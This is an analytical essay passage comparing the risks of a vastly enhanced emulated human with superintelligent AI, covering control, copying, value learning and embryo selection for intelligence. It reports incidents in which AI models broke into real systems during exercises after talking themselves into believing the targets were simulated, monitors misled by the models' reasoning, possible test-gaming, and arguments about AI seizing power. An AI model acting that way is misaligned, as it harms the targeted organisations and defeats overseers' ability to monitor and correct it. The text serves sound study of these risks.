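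She might need a very large supply of computing power. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* (2026) estimates that one emulation would need as much as 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are powerful AI chips made by Nvidia. It puts the cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and the maximum speed at about five times that of a human. Even if adding chips could raise that limit, reaching a thousand times human speed would take 200 times as many. That would be two to eight million chips, at a cost of $4 million to $16 million an hour, so her suppliers would notice if she tried to run a second copy.

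*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) shows how much this depends on when emulation arrives. Sandberg, who studies future technologies, simulated 100,000 histories, varying his guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience. In 56 percent of the histories where emulation succeeded, computing power was the last requirement to be met. The first human-speed emulation then costs between $1 million and $1 billion in computing, so one a thousand times faster would cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion. But if neuroscience comes last, computers may by then be so cheap that a million dollars would run thousands or even billions of emulations, or a few very fast ones. In that case, withholding hardware would be hopeless. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

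Energy and location could also be constraints. In most of Sandberg's histories, an early emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world generates. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* considers a future in which uploads live in a few giant cities, where a few large bombs could kill them all. That would give ordinary people a terrible kind of leverage, and the uploads a strong reason to spread out or disarm everyone else.

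Using these powers could wrong her. Cutting the electricity to an emulation with no saved copy might kill a person, and doing so because of what she might do later would punish someone who had committed no crime. Slowing her to ordinary speed is much milder, because it leaves her with the life she had before. If her keepers had promised never to do anything worse, she would also have less reason to resist them.

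The last reply is that institutions restrain cleverer people every day. Judges fine companies whose lawyers are abler than the judges, and tax inspectors catch accountants who know more about tax. But the court has help, because the other side can hire equally good lawyers. Expert witnesses, rival firms and disgruntled colleagues help in similar ways. Nobody could hire a match for the first enhanced mind if she were the only one, so this reply is much more persuasive if there are others like her.

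### One enhanced mind or many?

A second reader in the institute's comment thread proposed uploading many people with varied values and characters and enhancing them all slowly, so that none got far ahead. They would have to stay closely in step, because if the second person reached full speed a month after the first, the first would already have had 82 subjective years alone.

Many such minds could expose one another's plots and compete for the hospital's business, which would reduce the danger of seizure and of dependence on one person, but they could also make accidents more likely. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by mistake in an ordinary year. If a thousand of them can each act alone, a catastrophe is almost certain. If every risky act needs approval from two others who each catch nine mistakes in ten, the risk falls to about 10 percent, and with four reviewers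 it falls to 0.1 percent. These figures assume that reviewers err independently. A thousand copies of the same woman would tend to miss the same mistakes, so extra reviewers would add little.

Ordinary people might not benefit even if the enhanced kept one another in check. Medieval barons sometimes restrained a king without doing much for the peasants, and a thousand enhanced people might share an interest in ruling everyone else, like the elite that Vinge feared. Ordinary people couldn't supervise them all, because following everything they thought would take a million people reading at once. Ordinary people would have to rely on some of the enhanced to protect them.

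Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Ten people reading at once could keep up with a mind running at ten times human speed, and courts would have some chance to adapt before any mind reached a thousand times human speed. They also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because a stock of scans would then be ready when somebody learned how to run them, and more emulations would be running from the start. They regard this prediction as weaker, and having more emulations would help only if the scans came from many different people.

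Much also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, and in that case they tentatively favour developing it in the open. If computing power is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more destabilizing, and openness could make matters worse. By stealing processors, the enhanced woman could exceed the limit her suppliers set, and run faster or make copies of herself. Theft would also upset a balance among many enhanced minds, because whoever stole the most would pull ahead.

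## What carries over from an enhanced human to an AI, and what does not?

If people could not safely rely on an enhanced woman who started out decent, it seems to follow that they should rely even less on a superintelligent AI. Written out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We would not trust a greatly enhanced human with power that nobody could check.
2. A superintelligent AI would be less like us than that human.
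3. The less a powerful mind is like us, the less reason we have to trust it.

Therefore, we should trust a superintelligent AI even less than we would trust the enhanced human.

Critics have rejected each premise. Some would trust a carefully chosen human after a modest enhancement, which goes against premise 1. Others think an AI trained on human writing takes on human values, so premise 2 exaggerates the difference. Premise 3 often goes unstated, but it is the easiest to doubt, because likeness is only one ground for trust. A blind man may trust his guide dog more than a stranger because trainers have tested the dog.

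A made-up example shows how premise 3 could fail. Suppose an enhanced human has a 20 percent chance of dangerous motives, and other people would fail to notice and correct them 90 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent. Suppose an AI, being stranger, has a 50 percent chance of dangerous motives. The AI is still safer if people fail to notice and correct them less than 36 percent of the time, because 0.5 × 0.36 is also 18 percent. The comparison therefore depends on how well people can detect and correct dangerous motives, as well as on how strange the AI's motives are.

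### Four minds with the same power

One participant in an online debate about AI risk tried to isolate the effect of a mind's likeness to humans by keeping its power fixed and varying the kind of mind. In the first case, engineers upload a random modern American, run the upload at a thousand times normal speed, make a billion copies and put them to work throughout the economy. The copies do as much thinking in a year as a trillion ordinary people. Automatic training makes them more capable every week, and after a few years they in effect run the world. It occurs to them that they could seize full control if they wanted to.

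The second case replaces the American with a random person from the past 10,000 years, whose culture would probably clash with ours. The third uses an intelligent octopus from an alternate Earth where evolution took a different course. The last uses an artificial neural network with no evolutionary past, body or family. For each case, the participant gave gut estimates of the chance that the mind would seize power and the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

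| Mind in charge | Seizes power | Existential catastrophe | Catastrophe, given a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random modern American | 90% | 15% | 17% |
| Random human from the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Intelligent octopus | 98% | 75% | 77% |
| Artificial neural network | 98% | 95% | 97% |

The last column is the catastrophe figure divided by the seizure figure, assuming that catastrophe comes only through a seizure of power. On these estimates, nearly any mind in that position would take over, and its similarity to us mainly affects what it does afterward. The largest jump is between the human from the distant past and the octopus, so shared biology matters much more than shared culture.

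These are one participant's intuitions, drawn from the history of conquest, genocide and coups, and from how people treat animals. Others in the debate objected that the copies have an unusually good reason to rebel, because their owners have in effect enslaved them. Automatic training might also make the copies enjoy the work, which the first participant accepted as some reason for hope.

Another objection reversed the roles by supposing that you are the upload and your copies serve a planet of intelligent octopuses. You would probably not exterminate them, since by leaving them their planet you would give up almost nothing compared with everything else you could reach. The participant replied that many other people might not be so generous, and that factory farming shows that the powerful sometimes concede very little even when they could easily concede more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes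 forecasts about AI, took a similar view in an exchange about another octopus scenario. He thought the chance of extinction or worse was well above "small but non-negligible", though below 99 percent, because human groups constantly compete for influence and he saw no reason why octopuses or AIs would not.

The role reversal is a good argument against near-certainty of disaster, but it works only if the mind in charge cares at least a little about the octopuses. Most people care somewhat about other intelligent creatures; whether an AI would care depends on where its values come from.

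### Do AIs learn human values from text?

Those who reject premise 2 argue that the values we most want in an AI, such as fairness to strangers and respect for other people's property, spread through language and upbringing rather than instinct, often against selfish impulses. A language model learns from human writing, so it could pick up these ideals without the hunger, jealousy and love of status that make people fall short of them. If so, an AI might be closer to what we approve of than an enhanced human would be, as Vinge also thought possible.

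In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith offers some support for this. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to maximize reproductive fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. An AI model, by contrast, learns early in its training what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so later training can attach its motives to those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. But he thinks anyone who counts bad behaviour by AI as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

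*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a different way to make AI more like us, by building in counterparts of the drives that make people care about one another. If humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs presumably can too. Nobody yet knows what code would produce such drives.

Several accidents in 2026 showed how far the values in a model's training text govern what it does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The company later found a fourth case. At first it described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the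 models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that withdrew this explanation and faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was probably in a simulation and went ahead. Researchers later showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly said so only about 1 percent of the time.

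The researchers also replayed the exercise from just before the model committed to the plan. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, the same as before. Only a flat statement that the target was live on the public internet always stopped it from taking its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90 percent of the time if nothing came after the reminder, but only 40 percent of the time if the model had taken three more turns.

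These results partly support the claim that AI absorbs human values. The model could state the relevant rule and obeyed it when the evidence left no room for doubt. Explaining away inconvenient facts to finish a job is also a common human failing. Anthropic found no concealment, coordination between models or goals beyond the assigned exercise, and so no sign of an alien purpose. But human writing is full of excuses as well as ideals, and a model can know a rule without applying it honestly under pressure.

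The fault may not have come from text, however. During later training, models practise tasks and get rewards for success. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's practice runs, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so nobody was harmed, but the habit may have carried over to the real internet. No human grows up practising in thousands of realistic worlds where other people's losses don't count. The enhanced woman might acquire the same habit if she spent centuries practising in a simulated world, even if its designers meant well.

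A mistaken belief about internet access cannot explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### Can people inspect and correct an AI better than a person?

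The AI researcher Beren Millidge rejects premise 3 and holds that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, by kh, a writer on the forum LessWrong, answers him. kh assumes that a mind's values change fairly smoothly as its makeup changes. So if people today have fairly good values, somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies should too. kh compares this to drawing a target around an arrow that has already landed and then trying to hit it again. The best way is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way.

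This argument is a good one when changes are small, but a smooth curve can still rise or fall a long way over a thousandfold change. Millidge's case depends more on what engineers can do with a mind they have built than on what a mind is like.

Engineers know an AI's architecture, how it learns, and the data and rewards that shaped it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a brain, and someone who chose an embryo's genes would know even less about the adult's character. kh replies that we have a lot of experience raising humans, and that voters and politicians could picture millions of Einsteins much better than millions of AIs.

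Knowing how an AI was built has been less useful than one might hope. Anthropic had access to Mythos 5's training data and could rerun parts of its training, but it could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning or explain why the bias was so severe in that model. Anthropic had also not found the problem in its tests before release.

*Readable thoughts.* Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it without disturbing the model. A person would notice a brain scanner, and no scanner today could detect a plot. kh thinks the important point is that we already know a lot about how humans behave without reading their thoughts. Most people think it is very bad to kill or steal, and would not kill anyone in normal circumstances. That is reassuring about ordinary people, but less so about the enhanced woman, because her circumstances would be far from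 normal.

Reading an AI's thoughts can also be misleading. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed it the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. The model also admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when researchers told it that its answer was private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave only weak evidence, and one of them can produce made-up explanations.

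The same monitor would have caught the other two incidents that the company studied closely, though probably only because the model itself flagged the harm in one of them. That is a miss rate of one in three, close to the 36 percent at which the AI and the human in the made-up example were equally dangerous, but three incidents are far too few to estimate a real rate. Other safeguards did better. The company's newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but the company built them after seeing what could go wrong.

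*Control of training.* Developers can choose everything an AI learns from, whereas children find their own books and friends and often learn the opposite of what adults try to teach them. kh sees this lack of control as an advantage because enhanced children would grow up in many families, schools and countries, and no company would shape them all.

Human control over an AI is only as good as the decisions of the people in control. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of breaking the rules. The company released the version without this practice because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice a mistake.

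*Pausing and rollback.* Engineers can stop an AI at any moment, or restore a copy from before it went wrong. Biological people have no equivalent, but kh argues that slow change offers some of the same protection. If enhancement takes generations, people can think about each step before taking the next, and governments have time to pass laws. That would not help with a woman who sped up a thousandfold within a year.

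A pause helps only if somebody knows when to use it. One of the Claude incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records for others of similar severity and found none. Even a quick rollback restores only the AI, not the systems it has damaged.

*Direct editing.* If engineers find a harmful tendency in an AI, they can retrain it or try to alter the part of the network that represents the idea. They can't edit a brain this precisely. kh is wary of outside control over what a mind becomes, and trusts changes that people reach by careful reflection and would endorse. The evidence from 2026 supports Millidge more on this point than on the others. Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 a wider range of alignment exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst),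 fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored about 4.1. However, retraining sometimes teaches a model to pass the test that exposed a fault without removing the fault.

Once engineers have aligned one AI, they can make as many exact copies as they like, whereas every enhanced human would be different. Suppose each new mind has a 1 percent chance of dangerous motives. Among 1,000 separately raised people, about ten will be dangerous, and the chance that none is dangerous is 0.004 percent. With 1,000 copies of one AI, there is a 99 percent chance that none is dangerous and a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

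Copies are therefore better than different people if a single dangerous mind can cause a catastrophe, but worse if good people can restrain bad ones. One reader of kh's essay assumed the latter and thought it would be fine if 1 percent of enhanced people were psychopaths. This reader would even hand the future to about ten clones with greater intelligence, provided each had different genetic edits so they did not all share the same faults. The reader thus clearly rejects premise 1, though for an enhancement much smaller than a thousandfold.

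Both sides have in mind people with biological brains who improve over generations. The enhanced woman runs on a computer, so engineers could also pause, restore and copy her, and control what she sees. Those advantages come from her being software, so they aren't unique to AI, and using them on her without her consent would be a serious wrong. But she would lack some of the advantages that kh expects. Enhanced people with bodies would need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, which would give them a selfish reason to keep the planet habitable that an emulation or an AI would not have.

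kh also includes a consideration that has little to do with safety. If enhanced people killed everyone else, it would be very bad, but the future would still be human, with human art, science and traditions. Someone who cares about the long future may find comfort in that. The people they killed would not be any safer because their killers were human.

### Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

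Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives. If human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, a superintelligence with such drives would create a world that is worthless to humans. Carlsmith thinks that the motives of AI may well be strange, but he denies that catastrophe follows. (He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, and spoke only for himself.)

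He calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, whether or not it is kind. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. Premise 2 is ambiguous for the same reason. An AI could share our concepts but not our goals, or have goals close to ours based on slightly different concepts.

Carlsmith illustrates the second possibility with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout an AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An AI that cares about schmonesty might still behave well in every case it meets. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical counts as lying, but you could still rely on both of them to tell you the truth about a used car.

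How much an error in an AI's concept matters depends on how the AI uses that concept. Software can recognize a cat in an unfamiliar photograph even if its concept of a cat is slightly wrong. But if it searched for the most cat-like image possible, any error in the concept would shape the result, and the image might not look like a cat. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that searches for the best possible future. Carlsmith wants developers to build a less ambitious AI that follows instructions and recognizes a bid for power as something it must not do, which is more like recognizing a cat in a photograph than searching for the most cat-like image.

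He also points out that the standard argument about AI takeover applies even to a mind with perfect values. If it strongly wished to see those values realized, it would have a reason to take control from quarrelling, fallible humans. If so, sharing our values would not be enough to make the enhanced woman safe either. A settled refusal to take power would protect other people, and a mind could in principle have that without resembling us in other ways.

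Such a refusal is hard to build. Carlsmith accepts that an AI unwilling to lie might find a way to gain power without lying. The AI might give the rule too little weight when the stakes are high, or so much weight that the AI becomes useless. It might also fake good behaviour during tests. One reader added that people keep rules largely because they want to think well of themselves, whereas developers reward AI mainly for results, so an AI's commitment to its rules may be shallow. The Mythos 5 replays are consistent with this worry, because a reminder of the rules lost much of its effect within a few turns. But the clearest warning did work, which gives Carlsmith some support.

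His argument gives a good reason to doubt premise 3, but it does not show that the enhanced woman would be riskier than an AI. People already have a rough version of the refusal he wants. They resist death and brainwashing, so they are not obedient in the way he hopes AI will be, but hardly any of them are trying to kill everyone else. He also calls relying on strange motives extremely scary, and he wants researchers to find a way to avoid it before anyone builds a full superintelligence.

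### Would we know what to ask for?

Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that we might not be able to give sensible instructions even to an AI that wanted to follow them. A superintelligence would have options that no human has thought of, and our concepts might not fit them. Nobody can give an example of an option beyond human imagination, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

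In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, tasks that ants can understand. The humans never develop science, so they cannot stop a disease that destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans have more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the nests for the pleasure of killing them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

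In each of the next three memoirs, the humans are restricted in a different way. In one, they may study freely but not change how they act, so they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. In another, they may only give advice, so they can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infection. In the third, they may take only actions that ants would recognize, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug. Each restriction prevents something like the anteater farms, but also rules out the help the ants most need.

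The last two remove most of the restrictions. In one, the anthill is sacred, and humans fill planet after planet with laboratories to protect it exactly as it is. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides, with some controversy, that they would like to travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant.

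The analogy has limits, some of which Conitzer states himself. Ants did not design humans, and humans and ants are both products of evolution. Unlike ants, humans can also give general instructions, such as "ask before doing anything irreversible". Such instructions would rule out some disasters, but not the problem in the memoirs, because the answer to the AI's question might depend on things we could not understand.

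Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers have a milder kind of AI in mind. It might be only somewhat more intelligent than the best humans, so that people could follow its reasoning with effort. It might also be far ahead of us in speed or engineering but not in general understanding, or imitate people very well without understanding much. Such systems could still be extremely dangerous, but current alignment methods may suit them better.

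An enhanced human who is only faster is one of these milder cases. People could eventually follow her thoughts, so they could still tell her what they wanted. If she became a quality superintelligence, her neighbours would be in the same position as the ants, even though she was human and wished them well. But she would have an important advantage over an AI because she would remember being one of them, like a council member who had once been an ant. Conitzer excludes enhanced humans from his argument, but he considers an AI that knows everything about the brain and still has no idea what it is like to be a person.

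He thinks aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. One such problem is whether moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence could perhaps discover them and use them to fill the gaps in our instructions. But the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards, and few people would want an AI to act on that.

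### Which differences raise the risk?

The case of the enhanced human alone therefore does not settle whether a superintelligent AI would be safe, because an AI differs from her in some ways that would make it safer. These advantages depend mostly on inspection and training, which are improving but failed in serious ways in 2026. Most of the differences that make an AI more dangerous come from what it is and how companies build it, so better monitoring would not remove them. In the table, "up" means the difference makes an AI riskier than an emulated woman with the same abilities.

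| Difference | Enhanced woman | AI | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of values | Evolution, upbringing and a life among people | Human text, then rewards for completing tasks | Up, by an unknown amount |
| Selfish drives | Has the usual human ones | May lack them, but may have a strong drive to finish tasks | Down, if training adds nothing worse |
| Track record | Long experience of humans, though none of enhanced ones | A few years' experience of weaker models | Up |
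| Memory of ordinary human life | Has it | Has only read about it | Up, especially if the mind is far beyond human understanding |
| Knowledge of the design | Very little | Full records of training, but a poor grasp of the result | Down, slightly |
| Readable thoughts | Not with present methods | Partly, though written reasoning can mislead | Down, if people also check actions |
| Pausing, restoring and editing | Possible in principle, but could seriously wrong her | Routine | Down, if someone notices the problem in time |
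| Obedience | Few would demand that she accept shutdown or retraining | Developers can train for it | Down, if the training holds in new situations |
| Number of copies | One, unless someone copies her | Often very many, with the same faults | Up |
| Pace of change | Can stop at a chosen level | Competing companies keep releasing more capable models | Up |

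## Should people be made smarter before machines are?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt development of the most capable AI systems. They also recommend research on making people smarter, though not nearly as smart as the enhanced woman. These people would then work out how to build a safe superintelligence.

### A step or two beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another online companion to their 2025 book. They think the alignment problem is solvable, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who mistook being sure they could turn lead into gold for knowing how to do it, even though the two ought to feel different. The alchemists' mistakes did limited damage, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a mistake about superintelligence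 would kill everyone.

The plan therefore needs people who can get a very hard problem right the first time. Einstein came close when he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could test it with clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it would.

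Many AI researchers hope to get AI to solve alignment instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its answer was safe. But ordinary people couldn't fully check the enhanced researchers' answer either. They would have to trust the researchers' judgement and honesty.

An institution could test their judgement on other problems, such as predicting which difficult engineering projects will work at the first attempt. Someone who is right less than 99 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of making 300 correct predictions in a row, so a perfect record of that length would be good evidence of their accuracy. But it would take years to collect, and skill at predicting whether a reactor will work may not carry over to judgements about minds.

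As for honesty, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI does not. Enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive already share our basic social motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal for collaborators, adds that people have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

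### How far does "pre-aligned" stretch?

Yudkowsky and Soares limit this claim to modest, slow gains in people who are visibly altruistic from the start and who work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Even then, they think worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They also say that the researchers would not have to grow into vast superintelligences with their minds intact. Their argument therefore doesn't support a thousandfold change or the claim that the enhanced woman would be safe.

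They don't say where between those two points the claim would stop holding. Our experience of very intelligent people sets one limit. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so on a bell curve about one person in 31,000 scores above 160, one in 3.5 million above 175 and one in a billion above 190. That leaves about eight people alive above 190 and probably nobody above 205, and tests become unreliable well below those levels. We can therefore say with some confidence that people at 160 have ordinary human motives, but we have almost no evidence about people at 190. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Millidge says he thinks genetic methods might eventually produce IQs above 300, and warns that we wouldn't know what to expect.

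Another limit is whether others can still judge people who have been made smarter. Interviewers might not notice that a candidate 30 IQ points smarter than they are is only pretending to be kind. Colleagues as smart as the candidate would be more likely to notice, but the first person to become far smarter than everyone else would have no such colleagues.

Much of the danger in the enhanced woman's case comes from her speed and from the possibility of copying her, and genetic enhancement brings neither. A genetically enhanced researcher would still sleep, grow old and talk to her friends at their pace, and her values could drift over only perhaps fifty working years. "Pre-aligned" therefore seems a reasonable description of people who live at ordinary speed and whose reasoning the most capable unenhanced people can still follow with effort. Applying the term to anyone enhanced past that point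 is mostly a guess, and a thousandfold increase would go far past it.

Modest enhancement might also not stay modest, because enhanced researchers could develop a stronger form for the next generation. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of producing successors who keep its good values, the chance that ten generations in a row succeed is only about 60 percent, even though each step looks safe.

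### Would smarter people lower the risk from AI?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, now works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). In a two-part essay, he asks whether HIA would raise or lower the existential risk from AI. He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. He also assumes that the technology would be open to everyone, because restricting it to good people would be ethically fraught and probably impossible. His version therefore lacks one of Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguards, choosing people who are already altruistic.

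*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives reasons to think smarter people would lower the risk from AI. One uses Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Making people less intelligent would hardly make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest possible, so more intelligence would probably help.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that doing great good takes more understanding than doing great harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that reliably benefits people, so extra brainpower should help safety more than it helps AI capabilities. People who only want to build a powerful AI can also learn from repeated failures, but he thinks that people who want a safe superintelligence get one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

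Making people smarter might also weaken the motives for building dangerous AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to argue that the world needs a superintelligence to cure them. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, and Benson-Tilsen expects smarter leaders would see the danger more clearly. Those who didn't would find it hard to dismiss critics who were plainly smarter and better informed.

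*HIA and X-risk part 2* sets out the opposite case, though Benson-Tilsen does not believe every argument in it. It divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Smarter people would speed up Blue research most, because it depends most on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since people can do it on ordinary computers. Regulation depends less on difficult ideas than on explaining the danger, giving officials time to absorb it, and negotiating. Most of those officials would be adults born too early to benefit from enhancement.

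Amdahl's law shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that smarter people think twice as productively, and that thinking makes up 80 percent of the work of inventing superintelligent AI but only 20 percent of the work of agreeing on a treaty to prevent it. If the AI had been 30 years away and the treaty 25, they would now be 18 and 22.5 years away. Making people smarter would therefore cause the AI to arrive before the treaty. These numbers are made up, and some others would give a better result.

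Alignment research also needs ideas, but Benson-Tilsen gives reasons it might gain less from smarter people than research on making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can quickly see whether a change helped, and many teams can try different things at once. Alignment researchers get less useful feedback, because the most important problems may not appear until someone builds a superintelligence. Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, the one that was going to finish first still would.

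Enhanced people might also be harder to influence. Schools, friends and courts are used to people as they are now, and may be worse at teaching values to enhanced people or noticing when they lie. This is a reply to the reversal test, because it gives a reason the present level of intelligence might be a local optimum. Parents who choose strong enhancement may tend to be overconfident or impatient with rules, and may raise children who are the same.

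Benson-Tilsen's essay compares a smarter but no wiser person to a three-year-old with an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if it also had an adult's self-control, but without it the results would be disastrous. IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom, so scientists might raise one without the other. (The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have a similar worry, and want to improve people's morals as well.)

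One reader of the essay pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on the risks of AI, even after years of public warnings. This counts against the hope that smarter people would see the danger and act on it without being persuaded. It doesn't show that they would be bad at the work, since most of them have jobs and interests of their own.

Enhancement would be more likely to help if frontier AI were halted. Smarter people could no longer speed up large training runs, and the slow work of reaching an agreement would already be done. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that a ban could stop Blue research, so some of the risk would remain. Without a halt, it is hard to say whether smarter people would make AI safer or only make it arrive sooner.

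### What enhancement can do in 2026

Nobody can yet give a child 30 extra IQ points. The closest available method is embryo selection for couples using in vitro fertilization (IVF). A laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo and adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to produce a polygenic score. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), published in *Cell*, estimated how much embryo selection would raise IQ. Because following real embryos to adulthood would take too long, the researchers simulated embryos using the genomes of real people. Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score out of five raised IQ by an average of about 2.5 points above the family average. In *Questions and answers on our paper*, the researchers explain that an individual child could do much better or worse,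 because the score misses most of the relevant genes and cannot take account of upbringing. In the real families they studied, which had about ten children each, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families.

A standard formula gives the approximate gain in IQ points:

gain = *m* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *m* is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score lies above the average, about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *R*² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The formula halves *R*² because full siblings vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do.

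Polygenic scores have improved since 2019. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* reports one that explains 12 percent of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25. If it predicted differences between siblings equally well, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would raise IQ by an average of 4.3 points, and choosing from ten would raise it by 5.7.

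The real gain is probably smaller. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* explains that a score can predict differences between families partly because it reflects their ancestry and circumstances, which embryos from the same couple share. This problem mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits, according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*. Scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry.

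Companies' figures can make the gain look larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) describes a company that predicts a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. By the company's own method, the highest-scoring embryo would be only about 7.2 points above an average one. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a US self-regulatory body, concluded that the company had not shown that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The company said it would appeal.

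Selecting for intelligence could also have side effects. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, cites evidence that higher IQ increases the risk of Parkinson's disease. Ishii adds that children may resent their parents' plans for them and refuse to follow them. A programme to breed alignment researchers would face the same problem, since some of the children might prefer another career, such as music.

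With the 12 percent score, gaining 30 points in a single round of selection would require more than a quadrillion embryos. Stronger enhancement would probably depend on in vitro gametogenesis, the growing of eggs and sperm from other cells. Scientists could choose the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with those from another chosen embryo, and repeat without waiting for anyone to grow up. Six rounds at 5.7 points each would give about 34 points, if the scores stayed accurate and useful genetic variation did not run out. In late 2025, Millidge wrote that scientists had managed in vitro gametogenesis in mice but not yet in humans.

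Gene editing is further along for diseases than for intelligence. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to correct disease-causing genes in embryos. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that the company was still trying to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

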